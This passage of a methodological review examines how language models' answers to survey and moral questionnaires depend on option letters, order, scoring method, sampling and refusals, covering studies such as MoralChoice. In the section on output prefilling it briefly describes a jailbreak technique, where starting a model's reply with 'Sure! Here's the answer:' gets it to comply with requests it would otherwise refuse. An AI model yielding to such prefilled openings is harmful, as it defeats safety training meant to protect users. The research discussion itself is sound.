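Removing the letters also changes the extraction method, because the model now writes a whole answer instead of one token, and this may account for some of the improvement. Several models still showed a clear bias without letters, and in two Llama 2 models the bias rose slightly on two of the three exams.

The preferred letter also differed between models. LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when every correct answer was "A", and fell to 41.2% when every one was "D". The instruction-tuned Falcon-40B was most accurate with "D" (69.1%) and least accurate with "A" (38.3%). *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answers of a teaching exam in the same way and found that some models were mainly biased against "D" and did not particularly favour "A". "A-bias" is a fair name for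 the census result, but a researcher can't assume that a new model will favour "A".

Telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order did not help, and asking it to reason first helped only a little. Zheng and colleagues mostly read answers from first tokens, and *Look at the Text* (2024) raised the question of whether written answers are equally sensitive.

Option letters could affect answers to moral items more than answers to exam questions. A letter that triples the odds of an option would raise its probability from .50 to .75 when a model has no strong leaning on a dilemma, but only from .99 to .997 when a model strongly favors the correct answer to an exam question.

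### First or last?

People tend to favour options near the top of the list in a written questionnaire and the last options when the list is read aloud. Researchers disagree about whether models favour earlier or later options.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, reversed the options of 271 Pew questions and sampled 50 answers to each version from nine models. They also tested four other kinds of change that are known to affect people's answers, and typing errors, which are not known to. No model followed the human pattern on all five kinds of change, and every model reacted to typing errors. For option order, their printed formula is the number of times a model chose an option when it was listed last, minus the number of times it chose the same option when it was listed first. A human-like preference for options listed first would make this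 negative, but they count positive changes as human-like. This may only be a notation error, but it makes the direction of their order result uncertain.

*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) found a clearer result by putting 62 World Values Survey questions, some about which acts are morally justifiable, to nine instruction-tuned models. All nine leaned towards the last option, some weakly and some strongly. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option over 2,000% more often when it was moved to the end. An increase that large is possible only if the model chose the option less than 5% of the time when it came first, so the figure is better evidence about rarely chosen options than about typical ones.

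This doesn't contradict the census result, because the two experiments changed different things. Rupprecht and colleagues kept each number with its meaning, so "1 = Very important" was first in one version and last in the other. The shift must therefore have come from the option's position, since its label never changed. In the census experiment, the letters stayed in place while the order of the answers changed. A model can favour both the letter "A" and the end of the list, and in an ordinary layout, where "A" comes first, the two preferences would partly cancel.

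Reversing the options moved "Don't know" from the end of the list to the front. Any tendency to pick the last option would therefore have favoured "Don't know" in the original order and a substantive answer in the reversed one.

"Reversing the scale" can also mean keeping the numbers in order and swapping their meanings, as Andersen and Dichas did. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to models, describes a reversal in which "1: Very important" becomes "1: Not important". This changes both the number and the position of each answer, so it tests their effects together. If a study reports only that it reversed the options, readers can't tell which kind of reversal it tested.

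### Measurements on newer models

Larger models answered more consistently in Rupprecht and colleagues' experiment. After a change to the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often gave exactly the same distribution of answers on more than half of the questions, while Llama 3.2 1B did so on fewer than 5%. Reversing the scale was among the more disruptive changes for all the models, and most were less consistent on ten-point scales than on four-point ones. The World Values Survey uses a ten-point scale for its questions about whether acts are justifiable.

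The best evidence on recent models comes from *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), which put 20 moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning. Every configuration showed at least one statistically significant effect of wording, order or label. In yes/no questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 was on average 33 percentage points less likely to choose an answer when it came first than when it came last. All the sizeable order effects in Claude models favoured the last option, while the Gemini models favoured the first.

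With other pairs of labels, though, the same model's bias could reverse. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the combination of model and format, which would explain why earlier studies disagreed about it. Newer models did not reliably show smaller effects than older ones, although Claude Opus 5 had only small effects at its maximum reasoning setting. A researcher who wants to correct for order has to measure its effect on the model and layout in use.

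### Counterbalancing and its price

The usual remedy is *counterbalancing*, which means asking the same item with its options in different orders and averaging the results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues obtained their adjusted answers this way. An item with $n$ options has $n!$ orders, so covering them all takes two prompts for a two-option item and 720 for a six-option item. The 30 scored six-option items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire would take 21,600 prompts. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues stopped at 5,000 orders for their longest questions, and at 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost.

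A version that uses fewer prompts, *cyclic permutation*, moves the first option to the end and repeats until each option has been in each place once. It takes $n$ prompts for an item with $n$ options, or 180 for the questionnaire.

Neither version suits a Likert scale well. Five of the six cyclic orders cut the scale in two, as in 3, 4, 5, 0, 1, 2, and that odd layout may affect a model's answer regardless of the item. Santurkar and colleagues kept the survey's order in their main analysis because it preserves the scale. The natural compromise is to use two prompts, one with the scale reversed. This swaps the two ends but leaves the middle options in the middle, so averaging the two versions won't remove any preference a model has for positions near the middle of a list.

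Counterbalancing the option order is usually a better use of money than repeating a question in the same order. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of cultural values with two-option scenarios, cites an experiment in which models judged other models' answers. GPT-4 reached 60.9% agreement when all its repeated replies used one order and 62.5% when some used swapped orders, at the same cost. ChatGPT's agreement rose from 55.6% to 58.7%. The gains are small but make sense, since repetition doesn't correct for a model's preference for a letter.

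Zheng and colleagues propose a method, PriDe, that needs even less computation. It reorders the options on a small share of the questions, say 5%, to estimate the model's preference for each letter, then uses that estimate to correct the answers to the rest. That works for an exam with thousands of questions, but 5% of a 30-item questionnaire is only one or two items. PriDe also requires token probabilities, which many providers don't supply.

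### What averaging can hide

PriDe assumes that an option's letter and content each multiply its odds. If that is roughly right, simple averaging can make a real preference look like indifference when letter bias is strong, which is a problem for moral items.

Suppose a model would choose "agree" with a probability of .90, or odds of 9 to 1, if the letters had no effect, and the letter "A" multiplies the odds of whichever option it labels by 99. When "agree" is "A", its odds are 891 to 1 and its probability is .999. When it is "B", its odds are 9 to 99 and its probability is .083. The average probability is .54, which suggests almost no preference. Multiplying the odds from the two orders and taking the square root gives 9 to 1, which is the original .90. In the earlier example with .80 and .30, the same calculation gives .57 instead of .55, so the choice of average matters only when the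 bias is strong.

Some of the smallest base models in the census test may have had preferences that averaging concealed in this way. This explanation fits the largest ones poorly, because their answers were often spread almost evenly across the options before any adjustment. It is more likely that the questions had almost no effect on which letter those models chose.

In that case, counterbalancing has nothing to recover. An adjusted share of .50 on a moral item could come from a model that weighs two options equally, one that always answers "A", or one that ignores the question. Checking the A-bias along with the adjusted share identifies the model that always answers "A", because that model has the largest possible A-bias. Telling the other two apart requires more items, to test whether the answers change when the moral content does.

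Counterbalancing corrects only for the features the researcher varies. Huang found that some models still favoured the affirmative answer after he balanced order, labels and wording. When Didenko and colleagues changed the role, topic, language and temperature in their value scenarios, scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale, although the ranking of the 20 models largely held. A comparison between models may therefore hold even when a change of format makes each model's own score unreliable.

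## Pew and World Values Survey questions: token probabilities compared with written answers

The census experiment and most of Zheng and colleagues' tests took every answer from first-token probabilities. Chatbot users see only the text, which may begin with "Sure", name a different option from the most probable one, or contain no answer. Researchers have compared probabilities with written answers mainly on opinion polls and general value surveys, where few of the questions are about right and wrong.

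### Poll questions read in two ways

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran the first detailed test in *My Answer is C*. They chose 414 of the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used, all asking for views on public issues, such as whether the respondent has a favourable opinion of the United Nations. Six instruction-tuned models (three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral) each answered every question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. Wang and colleagues recorded the option letter with the highest first-token probability and, separately, the option that the written reply chose.

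They also varied how strictly the prompt required a letter. The low-constraint instruction was only to select one of the options. The medium-constraint one added "only give a single letter", and the high-constraint one added "start your answer with a single letter". A fourth version showed the format with a dummy question, whose options were "Option 1", "Option 2" and "Option 3" and whose answer was C.

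The written replies were hard to sort into answer categories. One reply chose two options, and another answered a question about moving house with a remark about surveying people's opinions on China. Searching for a capital letter followed by a full stop put only 55% of the test replies in the right category. Mistral 7B, used as a judge without any examples, classified 35% correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore labelled 2,070 replies by hand and trained a classifier on part of them. It was right on 99% of the held-out replies, and a version trained on only 80 replies reached 96%. Without the classifier, much of the apparent disagreement between token probabilities and written answers would have been due to sorting errors.

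### Mismatches and refusals

For Llama 2 7B, the first-token answer and the written answer differed in 66.2% of cases. This mismatch rate fell with model size, to 13.3% for Llama 2 70B, and was generally lower for the Mistral models than for the Llama models. The high constraint produced fewer mismatches than the low constraint in every model except one version of Mistral 7B, but didn't eliminate them.

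Refusals explain a large part of this mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the time, the highest rate of any model, while Llama 2 70B refused less than 10% of the time. If 51.4% is the 7B model's highest rate under any instruction, refusals account for at most 51 of its 66 percentage points of mismatch. The other 15 or more must then come from replies that chose a different option from the one the first token indicated.

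Unlike Santurkar and colleagues, Wang and colleagues kept Pew's "Refused" option and gave it a letter. A written refusal could therefore match the model's first-token answer if the letter for "Refused" was the most probable one. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has no such option, so every written refusal would be a mismatch, because the first-token method always returns a number.

The dummy example caused a different kind of error. With it in the prompt, the first-token method gave "C" as Llama 2 70B's answer about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the high-constraint instruction. The options were in a new order each time, so the model's opinions could hardly explain this result. The written answers were spread more evenly over the letters. When Wang and colleagues changed the example's answer from "C" to "A/B/C", as in Santurkar and colleagues' template, both the first-token and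 written answers shifted towards A and B. Unlike an exam question, an opinion question has no correct answer that an example can safely show. Abdulhai and colleagues had the same problem with their sentence about the sky, and sensibly picked its label at random.

These were models from 2023 and early 2024. Current ones follow format instructions much better, but they still refuse some questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) put value questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, 20 times each, and mapped the written replies to the scale. Refusal rates ranged from 0.8% for Mistral's large model to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Newer versions did not consistently refuse less. The rate fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.2 to 4.6% for GPT-5.5, but rose from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 20.8% for Opus 4.7. To compare the models on equal terms,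 Wightman and colleagues dropped the eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them on controversial topics or specific institutions. That is reasonable for their purpose, but on a moral questionnaire the same rule could remove the items where a refusal is most informative.

Refusal also depends on how the question is asked. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compared several ways of eliciting preferences from eight models. When asked directly for an exchange rate between two outcomes, the models refused in 8.6% of calls and gave valid answers in 71.9%. With another format, they gave valid answers in 92.3%. A model's refusal rate on an opinion poll is therefore a poor predictor of its refusal rate on a moral questionnaire.

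### Are written answers more stable?

Wang and colleagues measured consistency by calculating the entropy of each question's answers across the ten option orders. If they measured entropy in bits, as the same research group did in a companion paper, ten identical answers give 0 and a split of seven, two and one gives 1.16.

| Model | Low constraint: first token | Low constraint: text | High constraint: first token | High constraint: text |
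|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Mixtral | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.19 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.14 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The written answers were at least as consistent as the first-token answers in every model except Mixtral. But the largest differences are in the smaller Llama models, and refusals could explain some of that. A question that a model refuses in all ten orders has an entropy of 0. If Llama 2 7B did this on half of the questions under the high constraint, its average of 0.44 would mean about 0.88 on the questions it answered, no better than the first-token figure. Llama 2 70B seldom refused, and the advantage of its written answers nearly disappears under the high constraint.

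The companion paper, *Look at the Text*, used MMLU exam questions, which have correct answers, to test whether written answers are more stable than first-token answers only where the two disagree. Gemma 7B had a mismatch rate of 56.8%, and when the options were reordered, the entropy was 0.87 for its first-token answers and 0.56 for its written ones. Mistral 7B had a mismatch rate of 10.2% and an entropy of 0.52 for both. In models with high mismatch rates, first-token answers were also less accurate than written ones. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B's accuracy on MMLU was 41.0% from its text and 34.9% from its first tokens.

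One problem was that the first token was often not the answer. Llama 2 began its replies with a space token, and Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:". Reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma made the results slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers.

The researchers also added three options to each question: "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know". For the Llama 2 and Gemma models, this changed the first-token answer on a large share of questions, up to nearly 70%, and the written answer much less often. Adding options like these is a common way to check whether a forced-choice format imposed the answer. But with the first-token method, any extra options might shift the answers that much, whether or not the model is inclined to decline.

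MMLU's Moral Scenarios questions ask which of two described actions is clearly morally wrong by ordinary American standards. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 of them in its written replies, apparently because of its safety training, but the first-token method still produced an answer to each one. The written replies scored zero, the best possible score, on the measure of letter bias because none of them picked a letter.

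Models' answers may be less stable on value questions than on knowledge questions. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) changed the wording, layout, labels and option order of both kinds of question for four model families and measured how often the most common answer recurred. The average was 0.849 on knowledge questions and 0.787 on political and value questions. The figures were 0.873 and 0.743 when only the layout changed, and much lower, 0.485 and 0.328, when only the option order changed. Part of that drop may be an artefact if the study compared option letters instead of the answers they stood for.

 

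### Three scores for 206 value questions

Shen and colleagues tested whether the advantage of written answers over token probabilities carries over to values, using 206 questions from the World Values Survey. The questions cover 13 topics, including ethical norms, but they do not break down the results by topic. They tested Bloomz, Falcon, Mistral and several sizes of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, along with some base versions.

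They compared the first-token, sequence and sampled-text methods, with ten replies per question at temperature 1 for the last. For sequence scoring, let option $i$ consist of $T_i$ tokens with probabilities $q_{i1},\dots,q_{iT_i}$, each given the tokens before it. The inverse perplexity is their geometric mean, which Shen and colleagues rescale:

$$\text{ppl}_i^{-1}=\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{T_i}q_{ik}\Big)^{1/T_i},\qquad p_i^{\text{seq}}=\frac{\text{ppl}_i^{-1}}{\sum_j \text{ppl}_j^{-1}}$$

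They then changed the format in ways that should not matter. They used the plain prompt, the one that starts the reply with "Certainly! I would select option" and the one with the solved example about the fish. They reversed the labels, so that "Very important" went with D instead of A, and replaced the letters with numbers such as 0 to 3. For each change they calculated the mismatch rate and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions $p$ and $q$ with their average $m$:

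$$\text{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

All three methods gave unstable results, though less so in larger models. Sequence scoring was the most stable on average. When the prompt style changed, its distributions shifted least in every model, and its final answers changed least often in Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral. Written answers were more stable than first tokens against changes to the options in the Llama and Qwen families, but neither was consistently more stable when the prompt style changed, which qualifies the earlier results on written answers.

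### Why sequence scoring looks stable

Sequence scoring may be stable partly because its formula takes the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. Once a model has written "A.", the rest of "A. Strongly agree" is easy to predict, because the prompt contains the same words. Suppose each answer has four tokens and the three after the letter have probabilities close to 1. If the letters have probabilities of .80 and .20, the geometric means are .80^(1/4) = .95 and .20^(1/4) = .67, which rescale to .59 and .41. If another prompt gives the letters probabilities of .30 and .70, the sequence scores are .45 and .55. The first letter's probability has fallen from .80 to .30, but its answer's sequence score has fallen only from .59 to .45.

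The preferred option changes between the two prompts under both methods, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the prompts is .19 bits for the first-token scores and only .01 bits for the sequence scores. Taking the fourth root makes the probabilities in every distribution more equal, so the divergence shrinks even when the model is just as sensitive to the prompt. This can't explain the lower mismatch rates in three of the models, because taking the root doesn't change the ranking of the options when the answers are equally long.

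Taking the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities can favor longer answers. Suppose "Agree" is three tokens long and its letter has a probability of .55, while "Strongly disagree" is five tokens long and its letter has a probability of .45. If the remaining tokens are nearly certain, the geometric means are .82 and .85, so the longer answer is chosen even though its letter is less likely. A constant preference for long answers would make a model's choices more stable without making them more accurate.

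The wording of an answer can also raise its probability regardless of the question. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) proposed dividing by a baseline, the probability of the same answer after a short, neutral prompt:

$$\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})}{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{neutral prompt})}$$

This correction keeps a phrase from scoring higher just because it is common everywhere. It also gives researchers another choice to make, and these choices affect the results. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared raw, length-corrected and baseline-corrected scores with several other methods on questions about irony, metaphor and similar uses of language. No method was best for all four models, so researchers could pick whichever gives the result they hoped for.

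Sequence scores can also differ greatly from a model's written answers. *Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) compared both kinds of probability score with written answers on knowledge questions. For the chat version of Llama 2 7B on MMLU, label scores matched the written answers 81.4% of the time and sequence scores 53.9%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the figures were 82.9% and 26.4%. Most other models showed the same pattern, although sequence scores matched more often than label scores for Mistral 7B on MMLU. A researcher who chose sequence scoring for its stability could therefore record answers that users of the model would rarely see.

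### Scoring the wrong token

Both probability methods require the researcher to choose which token stands for each answer. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and "D" with a space in front is token 423. After a prompt that ends in "Answer:", the next token usually includes the space. If the researcher looks up the letters without the space, the probabilities may be tiny, and rescaling them to sum to 1 hides how small they were.

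In a hypothetical example, a model gives the tokens with a leading space probabilities of .55 for "A" and .40 for "B", and gives the bare letters .001 and .003. The correct result is "A", with a rescaled probability of .58. A researcher who reads only the bare letters gets .25 and .75 after rescaling, and so reports a fairly strong preference for "B". This is how the two forms could disagree on more than half of the World Values Survey questions. Some models, such as Bloomz, give more probability to the letters with a space, so Shen and colleagues counted both forms in their main experiments. The sampled-text method avoids the problem because a letter is the same in written text with or without the space.

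*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 models on exam questions and compared scoring the answer letter alone, after a space in the prompt, with scoring the space and letter together. Scoring them together gave higher accuracy, usually by one or two percentage points on MMLU but by more than 11 for Qwen 2.5 72B on another test. The choice also changed which model ranked first. The paper recommends scoring the space and letter together, and notes that Santurkar and colleagues and both papers by Wang's group scored the letter alone. Scoring the wrong token lowers accuracy on an exam, but a moral questionnaire has no answer key, so the scores would not show the error.

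Likert options are usually labelled with numbers, and some tokenisers split a number after a space into a space token and a digit token. All the options then share their first token, so the first-token method can't tell them apart. Researchers can avoid this by checking how the tokeniser splits each option in the actual prompt, then either putting the space in the prompt or reading the digit token that follows it.

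### Starting the reply for the model

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways the first token can mislead. In *misalignment*, the most probable first token isn't an option label, as in "I believe the answer is A". In *misinterpretation*, it matches an option label but has another function, like the article "A" in "A possible answer could be C".

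The proposed remedy is to start the model's reply with words such as "The correct option is:". This raised accuracy on MMLU from 33.9% to 72.1% for Gemma 2 9B, and from 63.1% to 68.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Seven of the eight models also improved on Moral Stories, a test about moral decisions, but Gemma 7B fell from 77.5% to 64.3%.

The technique has a serious drawback for moral questionnaires because it suppresses refusals. Cappelletti and colleagues adapted it from an attack on safety training, in which an opening such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. With such an opening, the score measures how the model continues a sentence the researcher began, which is better suited to predicting human answers than to describing the model's default behaviour.

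A simple check shows whether a first-token score needs such help. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of the options' first tokens before rescaling, and treat a median total below one half as a warning. An item like the invented example at the start of this report would fail, because its six numbers had a total probability of .35. Guo, Zhang and colleagues showed models an exam question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and asked whether 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 of 100 readers would get it right. Qwen3 4B began by answering the exam question on 118 of 120 items, and the five numbers had a median total probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. Rescaling still produced a forecast every time. In a larger test, the forecasts of three Qwen3 models were no better than chance at predicting which readers would be right.

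A low total is only a warning, though, and the reading may still be useful. In another of Guo and colleagues' tests, "True" and "False" had a total probability below one in ten million, yet their rescaled values still distinguished a model's correct answers from its wrong ones better than chance. A high total can also mislead, because it includes the probability of "A" as the first word of a phrase such as "A possible answer".

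### Greedy decoding, sampling and reasoning first

Researchers who use written answers must also choose how the model writes them. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 World Values Survey questions to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models either gave only a number or first justified their answer step by step, using greedy decoding or sampling at temperature 0.7. Libovický rescaled all answers to a range from 0 to 1 and compared the models' averages with those of people in several countries. The table gives the mean squared difference from the American averages for the English prompts.

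| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | .098 | .073 | .088 | .059 |
| Mistral 7B | .094 | .041 | .188 | .022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | .165 | .059 | .130 | .125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .082 | .074 | .199 | .062 |

For comparison, the difference between the United States and Britain is .009, and between Germany and Iran it is .069. Depending on the decoding, Mistral's answers after reasoning are therefore either fairly close to the American average or much further from it than German answers are from Iranian ones.

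Sampling gave a closer match in all eight comparisons. One reason is that greedy decoding, like a majority vote, leaves out minority answers. The most probable line of reasoning may also differ from what the model usually writes. Libovický found that the estimates needed about 100 samples to stabilize, whereas most earlier studies used one to ten.

Libovický recommends having models reason before answering, but the evidence for that is weaker. With sampling, reasoning brought three models closer to the American averages and took EuroLLM further away. With greedy decoding, it brought two models closer and took two further away. A closer match to the public is a reason to use this method for predicting people's answers. For describing a model, the better argument is that users mostly see longer replies rather than single numbers.

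Repeated sampling also adds little if the model always gives the same answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o answer Pew questions in the role of various people at temperature 1. In 57% of the combinations of person and question, all 50 replies were the same. Instruction tuning had increased this concentration in three model families. Current models differ widely. In Wightman and colleagues' data, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77% of the questions it answered, and DeepSeek V4 did so on 15%.

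### Do the answers fit together?

A model can match the average answer to every question and still combine its answers in ways that people don't. In surveys, people who want religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. To test for such patterns, Libovický treated each sampled run through the questionnaire as one respondent. The correlation between every pair of questions across runs gives a matrix $R^{\text{model}}$, and the answers of real respondents give $R^{\text{human}}$. The *self-correlation distance* is the overall size of the difference between them:

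$$d=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(r_{ij}^{\text{model}}-r_{ij}^{\text{human}}\right)^2}$$

The published values must have been scaled further. In a full matrix for 143 questions, the 1s on the diagonal alone would give a size of about 12, but the human matrices have a size of about 1.7. The comparisons still hold if the same scaling was used throughout.

The distance between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, while the distance between the models and the American respondents was never below 1.17. Mistral with reasoning and sampling matched the average answers best, but its distance was 1.62, and its answers were much more strongly correlated with one another than people's are. Llama 3 matched the averages less well but had a smaller distance of 1.29.

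Each run was a single conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers. Some of the excess correlation may therefore come from the model repeating a number or staying consistent with an earlier answer, rather than from rigid values. Most studies of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire have the opposite problem. If every item goes into a fresh prompt, nothing links the answers within a run, and any correlation across runs is accidental. The six purity items form one scale partly because people's answers to them tend to correlate. A model's purity score from separate prompts combines six answers without that correlation to justify it.

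### Stability and validity

A method that always returned equal probabilities would be perfectly stable, so a valid method must also respond to factors that should affect the answers. Shen and colleagues tested two such factors.

One test told the models which of six countries they were answering for and measured how much closer their answers came to that country's survey results. Nearly every combination of model and method improved. The first-token method improved most in the majority of models, while the written answers of Falcon, Mistral and some larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B, changed less. This smaller change is a weakness if written answers are used to predict national opinion, but not an obvious one if they are used to describe a model's default answers, which aren't supposed to represent any country.

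The other test used scenarios about everyday decisions, such as whether to take in elderly parents. A model that gives a high probability to "family is very important" should rate the family-minded action highly. The correlations between questionnaire answers and ratings were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, and for some smaller models they were absent or negative. Written answers gave the highest correlations in Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B, at around 0.4, but not in every model. At a correlation of 0.3, the questionnaire answers account for only 9% of the variation in the ratings. The ratings are also answers to a question about a scenario that GPT-4 wrote, so the test compares two kinds of stated preference. It doesn't measure what a model would do when a user asks it for help with such a decision.

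## MoralChoice: sampling replies and averaging over question forms

If a change of format can reverse an answer, a researcher can put every item to the model in several formats and average the results. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) built MoralChoice, a survey made up entirely of moral items, around this idea in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They used the sampled-text method and measured how much the wording affected the answers.

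### Scenarios and question forms

Each item describes a situation and two possible actions. In the 687 *low-ambiguity* scenarios, one action is clearly better. For example, a driver approaching a pedestrian can slow down and wait, or accelerate and hit the pedestrian. In the 680 *high-ambiguity* scenarios, neither action is clearly better. In one of them, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die, and the child can refuse or assist. (The paper gives a total of 1,767 scenarios, but the two sets add up to 1,367, which is also the figure in later work such as *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026).)

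The scenarios are based on ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "Do not kill" and "Do not cheat". GPT-4 drafted the low-ambiguity scenarios, and the researchers kept those in which at least two of three annotators clearly preferred one action. For the high-ambiguity set, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios, had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate more in the same style, and checked the drafts by hand. The annotators marked which rules each action broke but didn't judge whether the high-ambiguity scenarios were ambiguous, so that label is the researchers' own opinion.

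Scherrer and colleagues used three templates. The last column shows which reply counts as a choice of action 1, slowing down.

| Template | Instruction | Reply that counts as action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A/B | "Respond solely with A or B." | "A" if action 1 comes first, "B" if it comes second |
| Repeat | "Respond solely by repeating one of the following options exactly" | "I slow down and wait for the pedestrian." |
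| Compare | "Do you prefer" one action "over" the other? "Respond solely with yes or no." | "yes" if action 1 comes first, "no" if it comes second |

Each template appeared with the actions in both orders (a simple case of counterbalancing), which made six *question forms*. A header before the question told the model to give only the permitted answers and not to begin with "As an AI language model" or "I cannot". MoralChoice is therefore a forced-choice survey, although the model's replies could still break these instructions.

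The researchers tested 28 fine-tuned models, 12 open-source and 16 closed-source, ranging from an 80-million-parameter version of Google's Flan-T5 to GPT-4. They asked every question in a new conversation at temperature 1. They collected ten replies to each question form for each high-ambiguity scenario and five for each low-ambiguity one, for a total of 61,410 replies per model.

### From replies to a probability

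The quantity they wanted to estimate is the *action likelihood*, the total probability of all the replies that express a choice of a given action. For an action $a$ in a scenario $x$, it is

$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c(a)}p(s\mid x)$$

where $c(a)$ is the set of all replies $s$ that mean "I choose $a$". "A", "(A)" and "I would choose option A" all belong to the same set. Nobody can list every such reply, and the interfaces for Claude and GPT-4 didn't provide token probabilities, so Scherrer and colleagues estimated the likelihood as the share of sampled replies that chose the action. To sort the replies, they used a *mapping function*, which takes a reply and returns an action. Theirs was a list of rules. It looked first for an exact match with a permitted answer, then for variations they had seen in early tests, and then for matches after reducing words to their stems. The classifier that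 Wang and colleagues trained for poll answers does the same job.

The *marginal action likelihood* is the average over the set $\mathcal Z$ of question forms. Each form $z$ turns the scenario into a prompt $z(x)$ and has a weight $p(z)$:

$$p(a\mid \mathcal Z(x))=\sum_{z\in\mathcal Z}p(a\mid z(x))\,p(z)$$

Scherrer and colleagues gave each of the six forms a weight of one sixth. In this invented scenario, the numbers show how many of ten replies chose action 1:

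| Template | Action 1 first | Action 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| A/B | 9 | 5 |
| Repeat | 8 | 8 |
| Compare | 3 | 9 |

In total, 42 of the 60 replies chose action 1, so its marginal likelihood is .70. A researcher who had used only the first Compare form would have got .30 and reported the opposite choice. The model also strongly favored the word "no" in its Compare replies, giving that answer 16 times out of 20 (seven in one order and nine in the other).

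### Undecided, or swayed by the form?

As with the census questions, an average near .50 doesn't show whether a model is undecided or changes its answer with the question form. To tell these apart, Scherrer and colleagues began with *action entropy*. With two actions and base-2 logarithms, it equals the normalised entropy of the census experiment, so it is 0 when the model is certain to choose one action and 1 when the two are equally likely. They call the entropy of the average over forms *marginal action entropy*, which is .88 in the invented scenario.

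They then calculated two more figures. The *average question-form-specific action entropy* (QF-E) is the mean of the six entropies, one per form, and measures how undecided the model is when the wording stays fixed. *Question-form consistency* (QF-C) is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence that Shen and colleagues used, extended from two distributions to six. It compares each form's distribution $p_z$ with the average $\bar p$ by means of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL):

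$$\text{QF-C}=1-\frac1{|\mathcal Z|}\sum_{z\in\mathcal Z}\text{KL}(p_z\,\|\,\bar p)$$

With equal weights, the three figures are linked by a simple identity:

$$\text{marginal action entropy}=\text{QF-E}+(1-\text{QF-C})$$

In the invented scenario, .88 = .71 + .17. The .17 comes from differences between the question forms and is about a fifth of the apparent uncertainty. The next table adds two extreme cases.

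| Model | Choices of action 1 in the six forms | Average | Marginal entropy | QF-E | QF-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenario | 9, 5, 8, 8, 3, 9 | .70 | .88 | .71 | .83 |
| No preference | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | .50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always picks the action listed first | 10, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 | .50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average alone does not distinguish the last two models. In *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, Shi and Scherrer (2024) use the model that always picks the first action as their example of high certainty with low consistency.

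This distinction depends on sampling. Under greedy decoding, a model gives one answer per form, so QF-E is always 0 and all the remaining entropy looks like an effect of the form. Scherrer and colleagues confirmed this on six of the models. Greedy decoding gave much the same spread of marginal likelihoods, but they could identify the source of the uncertainty only by sampling at temperature 1.

They called a model uncertain if its QF-E was above .7, which corresponds to a split of about 80 to 20, and inconsistent if its QF-C was below .6. The second threshold is lenient. A model that chose action 1 with a probability of .90 in three forms and .20 in the other three would have a QF-C of just over .60 and count as consistent. The identity also means that no model can be both uncertain and inconsistent, because its marginal entropy would have to be above .7 + .4 = 1.1, and the maximum for two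 actions is 1. Shi and Scherrer report that no model was both, but this follows from the definitions and is not evidence about the models.

### Results by ambiguity

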